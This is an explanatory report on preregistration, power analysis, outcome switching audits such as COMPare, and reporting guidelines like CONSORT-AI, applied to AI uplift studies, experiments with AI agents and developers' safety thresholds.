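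The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was inappropriate for this study. He argued that it guards against searching many unrelated comparisons for a significant result, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, though probably by accident. Walsh (2024), in an independent account of the dispute, added that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

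Marcus had the stronger argument on the main question, but some of his own statistics show the opposite temptation, to overstate the evidence that GPT-4 helped. He stressed that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would put at least four of those five successes in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also treated the GPT-4 group's lead on all five tasks as five independent coin flips, even though the same 50 people did every task.

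If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome in a dated plan beforehand, one uncorrected test would have been enough. Without such a plan, readers cannot tell whether total accuracy was the main question from the start or was picked out because its result stood out. Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

OpenAI acknowledged that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm. Given this, the phrase "at most" in its conclusion was too strong.

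The correction can make a real effect much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 really raised experts' scores by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test at a threshold of 0.05 would detect this effect about 54% of the time. At a threshold of 0.001, it would do so about 8% of the time.

Preregistration does not ensure that a study can detect a real effect. A developer could register 50 tests, a strict correction for multiple comparisons and 25 people per group, follow the plan exactly, and still be very likely to miss a real effect. The plan also has to show that the study could detect a dangerous effect if there is one.

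### Ruling out an effect that would matter

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that uplift studies put avoiding missed effects ahead of avoiding false positives, reversing the usual priorities. Researchers would decide on the smallest effect that would worry them, then recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it. They would use a lenient correction for multiple tests and report both corrected and uncorrected p-values. If they found no significant effect, they would have to run an equivalence test before claiming that the model was safe.

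Suppose graders mark a task out of ten, scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and experts agree in advance that an uplift of 1 point would be a concern. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² × (2 / 1)² ≈ 87.

The first 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold and the second from the 95% power. The last bracket is the standard deviation divided by the smallest effect of concern. Because it is squared, halving that effect quadruples the required sample. With the more common target of 80% power, the second 1.645 becomes 0.84 and about 50 people per group are enough.

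An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model's effect is large enough to matter, and researchers need evidence to reject it. A weak study therefore fails to show safety, whereas in an ordinary test it would leave the assumption of no effect standing. In the standard equivalence test, researchers set an upper and a lower limit and test against each. At the 5% level, they can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. The upper limit matters most in an uplift study, since a model that makes attackers less effective is rarely a safety concern.

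Suppose the group with AI scores 0.4 points higher in the example above. What researchers can conclude depends heavily on the size of the study:

| People per group | 90% confidence interval for the uplift | Significant uplift? | Uplift of 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.55 to 1.35 | No | No |
| 100 | −0.07 to 0.87 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 0.07 to 0.73 | Yes | Yes |

A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" after either of the two smaller studies, but only the one with 100 people per group is reassuring. The largest study finds a significant uplift but is also reassuring, because the uplift is smaller than the level of concern.

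The limit is the easiest part to abuse, because a developer that sets a high one can meet a demanding power target with a tiny study. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting. If 10% of people succeed at a task unaided, a fivefold increase means 50%, and about 23 people per group would give 95% power to detect it. Detecting a doubling, from 10% to 20%, would take about 270 per group for the same power.

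Nobody yet knows where the limit should be. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was unclear what increase in access to information would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit thresholds. Until regulators do, a developer should at least have to publish and justify its limit before it sees the data, since almost any result looks acceptable if the developer can change the limit afterwards.

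Lenient corrections also have a drawback, because more false alarms would mean more restrictions on legitimate biologists for no benefit. Naming a single primary outcome is a better solution where the research question allows it, because one test needs no correction.

### Experiments with AI agents as the participants

Some behavioural experiments now put AI agents instead of people through economic games, moral dilemmas and negotiations, either as cheap stand-ins for human participants or to study how the agents themselves behave. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that this work needs preregistration even more than experiments with people do. Vaccaro was also lead author on the uplift proposals, which are a separate paper.

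One reason is that researchers have many choices to make. They have to pick a model and version, the wording of the prompt, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. They must also decide how to handle refusals and how to turn free text into a score. The other reason is that a new run with agents takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas trying a new design on people means recruiting and paying them again. Researchers usually don't report the abandoned attempts in the paper.

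Vaccaro tested how far such choices can move a result, using an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment on language models, varying the model family, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could choose three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the finding was robust. The experiment shows how much room researchers have to select results, but it doesn't measure how often they do so.

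Researchers who use Vaccaro's preregistration template specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for refusals and unusable answers. They also have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. To claim that a result holds across models, they must list the models in advance and report them all.

Vaccaro quotes a 2023 paper in which the economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration could bring much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others say that shared code is enough, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them all, and that shared code reproduces only the version the researchers kept.

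Rerunning an experiment is also a weaker check with models than with people. A new sample of people will often show that a result was due to chance. But if a finding depends on a quirk of one prompt and one model, rerunning that prompt on that model will probably reproduce it. A useful confirmation needs prompts, questions or models that the researchers did not use while exploring. They can register that wider set in advance and, at these prices, can usually afford to run all of it.

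Preregistration is hard to enforce because a researcher can try 50 prompts, register the fifty-first and not mention the others. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can lie but hopes that a dated record makes lying riskier. The model provider's usage logs might expose some cases, but when a developer studies its own model, it is the one that holds those logs.

Uplift and oversight experiments involve many of the same design choices, because each uses a model with a prompt and settings. Researchers designing an oversight experiment could run repeated pilots, adjusting how obvious the AI's planted errors are until participants catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An analysis plan that covers only the statistics would not reveal this, so the plan should also specify the AI system that participants will see and describe how the researchers arrived at it.

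### Fast models, early research and late plans

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models advance from week to week, while a large uplift study can take months. Writing a plan takes little of that time, most of which goes on recruiting and testing people. Because a named model may soon be obsolete, researchers can instead commit to using whichever of the developer's public models is strongest on the first day of recruitment. They can also specify what will happen if a better one comes out halfway through. Vaccaro's template for AI agents allows staged plans of this kind. For example, if agents get less than 20% of answers right in a pilot, the researchers make a change that they specified beforehand.

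The objection is stronger against registered reports, because peer review has to finish before data collection starts. It also applies to Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal that AI institutes review protocols in advance, unless the reviewers can answer within days.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose keeping up with new models by predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a threshold. This could save a lot of time, but it gives analysts more choices to make, such as which benchmarks to include. The paper lists only nine public evaluations, so a formula that uses several benchmarks could fit those results almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting uplift from the next model. The forecasting method would therefore need its own preregistered test.

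Another objection is that much safety research is too exploratory to plan. Besançon and colleagues answer that preregistration is "a plan, not a prison", since researchers may change course if they say so and explain why. PREP-Eval also lets evaluators return to an earlier stage and revise the plan if they document the change. But Miriah Meyer, one of Besançon's co-authors, argued in a panel discussion described in their paper that design research constantly changes direction, and that preregistration could impose the values of hypothesis testing on work with other aims.

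Meyer's point seems right for much early safety work, in which a team is still finding out which tasks are feasible and what to measure. Preregistering a first pilot achieves little. But a developer that cites a study as evidence that a model is safe to release is treating the study as a test of a hypothesis, so readers can fairly ask for the preregistered plan.

The most damaging objection to preregistration is that plans can be vague or late. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its registry entry predated the end of the trial. When they required an entry before the start, the number of qualifying papers fell from 83 to 29. Late registration may be harmless in a field trial that takes years to produce outcomes, but not in an online experiment that is over in a day. The important date is therefore when analysts could first compare the two groups' outcomes, and a study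 should report it next to the date of its plan.

Brodeur and colleagues posted their own plan after collecting the test results but, they say, before analysing them. Because they cannot prove this, they ask readers to treat the whole study as exploratory. Safety researchers could likewise call an analysis confirmatory only if an outsider can verify that the plan was posted before the analysis began.

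Vague plans are easier to prevent, in principle. A registry could reject any entry that lacks a single primary outcome with its scoring rule, the sample size, the smallest effect of concern, the exact test and the version of the AI system. But the economists' registry does not vet the plans that authors upload. Even a requirement to register does little if nobody enforces it. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test results that Brodeur and colleagues collected from those journals came from preregistered trials.

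## Outcome switching and how to check for it

Even a precise plan posted on time doesn't help readers if the paper switches outcomes, which means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so. Declared changes don't count, because researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome. For example, a task may turn out to be impossible, or an instrument may fail. CONSORT, a reporting checklist for randomised trials that hundreds of journals endorse, allows changes after a trial has begun if the paper lists and explains them.

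Suppose researchers plan an oversight experiment in which people look for errors planted in an AI's answers. The primary outcome is the share of errors that participants catch within ten minutes, and a secondary outcome is the time they spend on each answer. The paper could depart from this plan in five ways:

| Form of switching | What appears in the paper |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Nothing about the share of errors caught |
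| Added | A rating of trust in the AI, absent from the plan but presented as if planned |
| Promoted | Time per answer as the main result |
| Demoted | The share of errors caught, but only among the secondary results |
| Redefined | The share of errors caught within thirty minutes instead of ten |

Researchers often combine these forms of switching, since promoting one outcome usually means demoting or dropping another. Redefinition is the hardest to notice because the outcome keeps its name, yet it can change the conclusion. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one medical trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, for which 1 means no effect, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89.

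### The COMPare audit

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five appeared on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals. For each trial, the team took these steps:

1. Find the last plan dated before the trial started. The team preferred a full protocol and used the registry entry only if no such protocol was public. Registries keep old versions, so later edits did not get in the way.
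2. List every primary and secondary outcome in that plan, including when the researchers meant to measure it.
3. Search the paper and its appendices for each outcome, and note whether it appears as primary or secondary.
4. Flag every outcome that is missing or has changed rank, and every new outcome that the paper does not identify as new. Declared changes counted as correct, and the team did not judge the reasons.
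5. Send the journal a standard letter listing the differences, and post the full coding online.

One researcher coded each trial, another checked the coding, and a senior academic then repeated the whole extraction. This work took between one and seven hours per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
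| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 58 | 23 |

The papers reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The 58 letters overstate the problem for the trials' main conclusions, because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. The *New England Journal* reported all but one of its primary outcomes correctly, yet 20 of its 22 trials needed a letter. The share of trials that left out a planned primary outcome altogether is a better measure of serious misreporting. Across all five journals, that was 13 of 67 trials (19%), which is still high for some of the most prestigious journals in medicine.

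The team learned of two mistakes in its own coding, among 756 discrepancies. Both involved outcomes that the papers mentioned only in running text and in different words from the plan. There may be other mistakes that nobody noticed. The team also added two outcomes that were not in its own protocol, and said so in the paper.

### How editors and researchers replied

The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. That is true, but the comparison can take up to seven hours, and few readers will do it. Editors at both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but their papers included undeclared new outcomes, an average of 2.9 per trial in the *New England Journal* and 4.1 in *JAMA*.

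Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and accused Goldacre and colleagues of treating every change as bad science. The accusation was wrong, because the team accepted any change that a trial's authors declared. The editors' complaint that registry entries are often vague or out of date was more persuasive. Goldacre and colleagues agreed that a protocol is the better source, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, and none of the *Annals* trials did.

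In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 research teams to the 23 published letters. They judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Goldacre's team was a party to the dispute, so readers may want to read the letters, which are online.

One team objected that the audit counted every measurement time as a separate outcome. The team's paper had reported symptoms of depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and the audit counted 21 undeclared outcomes in it. The objection is fair about the totals, since 365 undeclared outcomes does not mean 365 different things measured. But an audit still has to check timing in some way, because researchers could otherwise choose the time point with the most favorable result.

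A more important disagreement was about when a plan has to be final. The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested blood-pressure drugs, said they had followed a detailed analysis plan they had published before unblinding, when analysts learn which participants were in which group. Goldacre and colleagues replied that, under CONSORT, the paper should have listed any change made after the trial started.

A plan made before unblinding protects against the main danger, because analysts who don't know who received which treatment cannot choose an outcome that favours one treatment. But outsiders have to trust that the analysts were blinded, and the PATHWAY-2 team had listed different sets of outcomes in different public documents within a few months. Declaring a change takes one or two sentences and lets readers judge it.

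### How common switching is

Other audits have found similar problems. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review of 27 audits, found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined many more audits, covering 6,314 studies, and estimated that an average of 29% to 37% of studies had a primary outcome discrepancy and 50% to 75% had a secondary outcome discrepancy. Audits vary so much that a new one could plausibly find primary outcome discrepancies in 10% to 68% of its studies.

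Authors may have declared some of the discrepancies these reviews counted, but many of the audits did not record whether they had. In the audits that did check, declarations were rare. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) found that primary outcomes differed from the registry in 104 trials, or 49% of those it could compare. Only 16 of the 104 reports disclosed the change. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, 124 of 466 journal articles had primary outcomes that did not match the registry at all, and another 98 matched only in part. Only four articles gave specific reasons.

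The COVID-19 audit is especially relevant to AI safety, where researchers often post papers online as preprints before peer review. Kapp and colleagues found no major difference between preprints and journal articles. Most aspects of the reporting had not improved much in the preprints that journals later published.

Audits differ on which form of outcome switching is most common. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. Researchers had changed the time of measurement in 32 of the 76, dropped a primary outcome in 21, and promoted a secondary one to primary in 13. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found changes in 130 of 389 trials, and changes in timing made up a much smaller share of these. In about half of the 130, researchers had either left out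 a registered primary outcome or no longer labelled it as primary.

Prieto and colleagues point out that a discrepancy does not prove that anyone was seeking a favourable result, but there are signs that some researchers do. The paper describes one set of trials in which 54 of the 82 major discrepancies with a known p-value (66%) favoured a statistically significant result. It also cites a finding that trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects. Auditors would most like to check the outcomes that researchers dropped, but they usually cannot see those results.

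Some undeclared additions come from peer review. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 258 authors of trials in leading journals. Only 3% said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, but 36% had been asked for extra analyses. Most agreed to these requests, often to avoid rejection, and 77% of the resulting articles did not tell readers that the extra analyses were unplanned. These figures are rough because 29% of the invited authors took part.

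Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine. The 2023 review included only one audit from economics and one from psychology that looked beyond clinical trials and systematic reviews. It found weak evidence that switching is more common outside medicine, but it included too few audits to be sure.

### Auditing the Active Site trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which compared novices with and without AI, is a good test of the procedure because they documented their plans and changes unusually well. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025.

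The team registered a plan on AsPredicted before participants began. It registered a separate statistical analysis plan there after the trial had started but before unblinding. By COMPare's rule, an auditor should judge the paper against the earlier document. Both are now public, and a full audit would compare them line by line. The paper's own account is enough to identify the main changes:

| Change | When the team made it | Effect on the primary outcome |
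|---|---|---|
| An easier standard for moving on from the warm-up task | Day 2 | Indirect, since more people could attempt the core tasks |
| Fisher's exact test instead of a z-test | After the start, before unblinding | None that matters |
| A fivefold lower threshold for success in producing virus | After the last session, before unblinding | Unclear, but it made success easier for both groups |

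Hong and colleagues declared all three changes in the paper and gave reasons, so COMPare would have counted them as correct. The timing resembles that of PATHWAY-2, but importantly, readers can see from the paper what changed.

Switching from a z-test to Fisher's exact test was sensible because only nine people succeeded. The z-test relies on an approximation that works badly with so few successes, and the exact test does not need it. On the primary outcome, the p-value is 0.76 with the exact test and would have been about 0.64 with the z-test, so the difference is not significant with either.

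For one secondary outcome, however, the choice of test mattered. In the cell-growing task, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059, which is not quite significant. An uncorrected z-test gives about 0.042, which would be significant, but a common correction raises it to about 0.059. The stated reason for changing the test, too few successes, doesn't apply to this task. The analysts could not have chosen the test to hide the result, because they did not yet know which group had done better. But the example shows why a plan should name the exact test, including any correction, and why readers shouldn't treat p-values just above and just below 0.05 as very different.

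The lower threshold for virus production deserves more attention because that task is part of the primary outcome. The team explained that it had given participants too little material to reach the original level reliably, so it set the new level to match what its own staff could achieve. The change was reasonable, and blinding again guarded against bias. The lower threshold also didn't favor a null result, since more successes make an effect easier to detect. Publishing the primary outcome under both thresholds would be the best way to settle any remaining doubt, and would add only one line to a table.

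All three changes therefore look harmless. The team also reported the disappointing primary outcome first and acknowledged the trial's low power, with only about a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success.

### Results that readers could mistake for the main finding

Even a paper with no switched outcomes can leave readers with the wrong main result. Some readers have treated one trial's primary outcome as proof that AI was no use, as in the forum post titled *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, but the trial was too small to show that.

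Other readers may get the opposite impression from the later pooled estimate, that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The pooled model gives about an 85% chance of any benefit and roughly a one-in-seven chance of no benefit or harm. Pooling uses information that the primary outcome leaves out, and the other models Hong and colleagues tried gave broadly similar pooled results. But this was an exploratory analysis of a different outcome. The abstract correctly labels it "post-hoc", but ends by describing AI as "associated with a modest performance benefit", without repeating how uncertain that benefit is.

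The discussion section makes a stronger claim about cell growing, stating that access to AI "did improve" performance, although the planned comparison of everyone in the trial was not significant. The claim has some support, since the AI group succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. However, the time analysis was exploratory, and many other measures in the trial showed no clear difference.

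Active Site's public summary is less clear about which analyses were planned. Just after the primary result, it gives a "best estimate" that AI multiplies a novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4. That range matches the later pooled model's estimate for the core tasks, while the planned analysis gave a much wider range, from 0.24 to 2.62. The summary does not mention that the narrower range comes from an analysis devised afterwards. This isn't outcome switching in the paper itself, but someone who reads only the summary gets an exploratory estimate in place of the planned one. Auditors should therefore also check summaries, abstracts and press releases, which many more people read.

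Counts of steps can also mislead, because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the four before it, so a small early lead can show up repeatedly. The AI group's lead at 21 of the 22 steps that the paper tracked is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. (The summary's figure of 16 out of 17 probably covers only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps between them.)

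### What the forecasts add

Active Site also had people predict the result before it was known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Dated predictions make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
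|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, strong forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than people expected. How far the trial supports this depends on how one measures usefulness. The overall forecast implied that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. That gain of about 15 percentage points is well above the trial's upper limit of 6.9, but the ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's planned interval for the ratio, which extends to 2.62. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial shows that novices did much worse than forecast, with or without AI, but it does not rule out that AI roughly doubles a small chance of success.

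Parry and colleagues asked people for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems about right, because the trial showed more about how hard the work is than about how much AI helps.

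### Who could run the checks

At COMPare's pace, one person could check all nine public uplift evaluations on Vaccaro and colleagues' list in 9 to 63 hours. By comparison, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to one of its authors in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The larger obstacle is that checking requires a dated plan. University researchers could audit the studies with public plans, and a government AI institute could audit those whose plans must stay secret.

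Sending peer reviewers a study's registration may not be enough to prevent outcome switching. The 2023 review describes a trial that tried this at medical journals and found no reduction in discrepancies. It also mentions a small study in which journals assigned one reviewer to look for them. That study tested only whether the arrangement was feasible, but the idea is sensible because shared tasks often go undone. Funders of AI safety experiments could pay for such a reviewer and make the final instalment of a grant depend on the check.

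Checkers would also need somewhere to send corrections. A model report has no journal editor, and the developer can ignore a letter. But researchers can revise a preprint within days, while *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. COMPare posted its coding online whether or not the journals cooperated, and an AI safety project could do the same.

A language model can read a plan and a paper in minutes and list the outcomes that do not match, which could make checking much less work. Its accuracy is less certain, since COMPare relied entirely on people, as did Kapp and colleagues. Kapp and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 96.6% of judgments when they coded the same trials, which is a reasonable target for a tool. COMPare's public coding of 67 trials could serve as a test, but models may have seen it in training, so a new set of trials would be better.

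Checking is likely to be difficult when an outcome appears in the paper under another name, when the plan is too vague to compare with anything, or when a trial has several plans that contradict each other. Renamed outcomes caused both of COMPare's known mistakes. Timing is also easy to get wrong. While defending one trial, the *New England Journal*'s editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment.

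Even a good tool would wrongly flag too many papers to be used without human review. Suppose it checks 100 papers, 33 of which contain a switched primary outcome. If it catches 90% of the switches and wrongly flags 10% of the other papers, it will flag about 30 papers correctly and 7 wrongly, so nearly one flag in five would be false. A person should therefore confirm each flag before writing to anyone, which is quick if the tool quotes the relevant passages from the plan and the paper. The tool would still save most of the work and miss only about three of the 33 switches.

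Speed is another reason to use such tools. According to the METR post, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. An audit that arrives months later is too late to influence the release decision, though it can still correct the record.

### When a developer changes its threshold or test

Developers also make commitments outside individual studies, such as the capability thresholds in their safety policies. If a company raises a threshold after a new model comes close to it, the change looks a lot like outcome switching. Whether the comparison is fair depends mainly on what the company had promised, what it knew when it made the change, and whether it told readers.

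Researchers measure outcomes and use thresholds as rules for making decisions. The closest equivalent to a threshold in a trial is the limit in an equivalence test, which separates effects that matter from those too small to matter. Moving that limit can turn an alarming result into a reassuring one without changing the data, and can also remove a developer's obligation to add safeguards.

COMPare counted any declared change as correct, since researchers often have valid reasons for one. That standard is too lenient for thresholds. Readers of a medical paper can discount a change they find suspicious, but the public has no similar protection once a model is on sale. Raising a threshold before testing a model is similar to amending a protocol, so a dated explanation may be enough. If the developer has already seen the results, it should apply the old threshold to that model and save the new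 one for the next.

Active Site could lower its threshold safely because its analysts did not know which group would benefit. A developer testing its own model rarely has that protection, because its staff can see each result as it arrives. The developer could get some of that protection by asking outsiders who have not seen the results to approve any change.

Replacing a test is often legitimate. As the METR post explains, companies could until recently cite biology benchmarks on which AI did worse than experts as evidence of low risk. AI now beats experts on most of them, so companies have to replace them with harder tests or experiments with people. But this also gives companies a reason to drop a test just when its results become worrying. Readers can only tell whether the new test is better or just more convenient if the developer keeps reporting the old score, states when and why it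 chose the replacement, and runs both tests on at least one model.

An auditor could adapt COMPare's procedure by treating the developer's latest safety policy as the plan. The auditor would list the policy's thresholds and promised tests, look for each in the model report, and flag any unexplained difference. Comparing the report with the previous model's is also useful, but a difference there is weaker evidence of a broken commitment, because a company that ran a test once has not necessarily promised to run it again.

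Developers could also commit in advance to how they will interpret a result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the Active Site trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. In that scenario, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A company could likewise publish a list, before a study begins, of the safeguard it would add at each level of uplift. Anyone could then check its eventual decision against the list in a few minutes.

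## CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI in trials of medical AI

An auditor can compare a paper with its plan only if both contain enough detail. Medical researchers have a reporting guideline for each. SPIRIT covers the protocol they write before a trial, and CONSORT covers the report they write afterwards. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend these guidelines to trials of AI.

### The core checklists and their 2025 revisions

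CONSORT dates from 1996 and SPIRIT from 2013. A joint group revised both in 2025 after surveying 317 people, most of them statisticians or other specialists in research methods. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for the report of a trial, and *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 for its protocol.

Both checklists now have a section on open science. Authors must give the date of registration as well as the registry and number, so that readers can see whether registration came before the trial. They must say where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan, and where and how other researchers can get the anonymised participant-level data and analysis code. They must declare funding and conflicts of interest. Under a revised CONSORT item outside that section, authors must list important changes made after the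 trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned.

A recent paper on omega-3 supplements in pregnancy, *Genotype-informed docosahexaenoic acid dosing based on the FADS Indel*, is one example of full compliance with the open-science items. Its attachments include a completed CONSORT 2025 checklist, the analysis plan, the code and a spreadsheet of anonymised participant records. But the checklist only requires authors to disclose what they have done, so a team that keeps its data private can comply by saying so.

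### What the AI extensions add

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains each of the 15 items the same group added to SPIRIT. The two lists are nearly the same, except that a protocol must also describe any existing evidence for the system.

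| What the authors must state | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| The system's intended use and users | Whether the trial tested the job that a hospital would want the system to do |
| The version, and any change during the trial | Whether the result applies to the version now on sale |
| How they obtained and selected the input data | Whether the system would do as well on ordinary data |
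| How they handled poor or missing data | Whether they left the system's failures out of the results |
| The expertise and training that users needed | Whether other users would get the same result, and whether an error was the user's or the system's |
| The system's output and how it fed into decisions | Why the system helped or failed, for example because doctors ignored good advice |
| Any analysis of errors, or the reason for not doing one | How dangerous the mistakes were and which patients they affected |
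| Whether and how others can get the system or its code | Whether independent researchers could repeat the trial |

Suppose a hospital tests software that looks for broken wrists on X-rays. Many papers would describe the treatment like this:

Emergency doctors in the AI group read wrist X-rays using a deep-learning tool, while doctors in the comparison group read them as usual.

A description that follows CONSORT-AI would be much longer:

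> Junior emergency doctors used version 2.3 of the software to help decide which adults needed a cast. The version did not change during the trial, but the earlier accuracy study tested version 1.8. Radiographers sent every wrist X-ray to the software without selecting or editing any. The software rejected 48 as too blurred. Doctors read these unaided, and the patients stayed in the AI group for the analysis. For the rest, the software gave the probability of a fracture and, if it exceeded 50%, drew a box around the suspect area. Doctors had 20 minutes of training and could overrule the software. A specialist reviewed all 14 fractures missed in the AI group, and nine were in the same small bone. Hospitals can license the software, but its code is not public.

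The sentence about blurred X-rays matters because the way a trial handles them could decide its result. Suppose that each group has 200 patients with a broken wrist, and that 30 patients in each group have X-rays too blurred for the software. Doctors find 80% of the fractures on clear X-rays and 50% on blurred ones, with or without the software. In the comparison group, they find 136 fractures on clear X-rays and 15 on blurred ones, or 75.5% of the total. If the researchers drop the blurred X-rays from the AI group only, its doctors find 136 of 170, or 80%. The software then appears to add 4.5 percentage points, and readers of the shorter description couldn't tell that the difference came from the dropped X-rays.

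The version number matters for a similar reason. A buyer who reads only the shorter description might assume that the earlier accuracy study tested the same software.

### DECIDE-AI and the first studies with users

Developers usually test a system with a few clinicians before paying for a large trial. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, covers these early clinical studies of AI systems that support people's decisions. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, a technical report on language models in clinical research, lists it with CONSORT-AI and other frameworks, each for a different study design.

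An early study need not have a comparison group. It is mainly meant to find out how people use the system and whether it is safe enough to test on a larger scale. In two weeks with five doctors, researchers might find that the doctors misread the wrist software's percentages, or stop looking at the rest of the X-ray once they see a box. The developer can then fix the display before the trial. The researchers have to report what changed and when, because the last doctor may have used a different system from the first. Even a full report of such a study can't show that patients do better.

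### How much researchers report

An early review of 41 trials provides a baseline because its search ended less than a year after CONSORT-AI appeared. It checked the trials against CONSORT-AI's 11 entirely new items. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several reviews that found the handling of poor-quality data to be one of the least reported items.

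A larger review in 2024 allowed more time for the guideline to take effect. It covered 65 trials, mostly from China, the United States and Japan, and scored them on all 51 items (the 14 new ones and 37 from the older CONSORT). The median trial reported 90% of the items. The ten trials that cited CONSORT-AI had a median of 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 that cited no guideline. This gap does not show how much the checklist helped, because careful researchers may be more likely both to use a checklist and to write a full report.

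The 90% figure can hide important omissions because every item counts equally. A trial scores as much for stating the system's purpose, which all 65 did, as for giving its version, which only 20% did. Only 42% reported whether others could get the system or its code, and 31% reported where to find the full protocol. A trial can omit five of the 51 items and still score 90%. If those five are the system's version, where to find the protocol, access to the system, the errors and how bad data were handled, an outsider has little chance of checking or repeating the work.

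Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, scored only the AI items. They found 65% of them in 19 trial reports and 68% in 21 protocols. The comparable figure from the 2024 review is its median for AI items alone, which was 86%. The protocols show that many gaps begin before the trial does. Only 11 of the 21 named the version of the AI that the researchers would use, and only five described a plan for analysing errors or explained why there was none.

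Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of generative AI trials, all but one of which tested a language model. Across the reports, authors fully reported about 49% of the applicable AI items.

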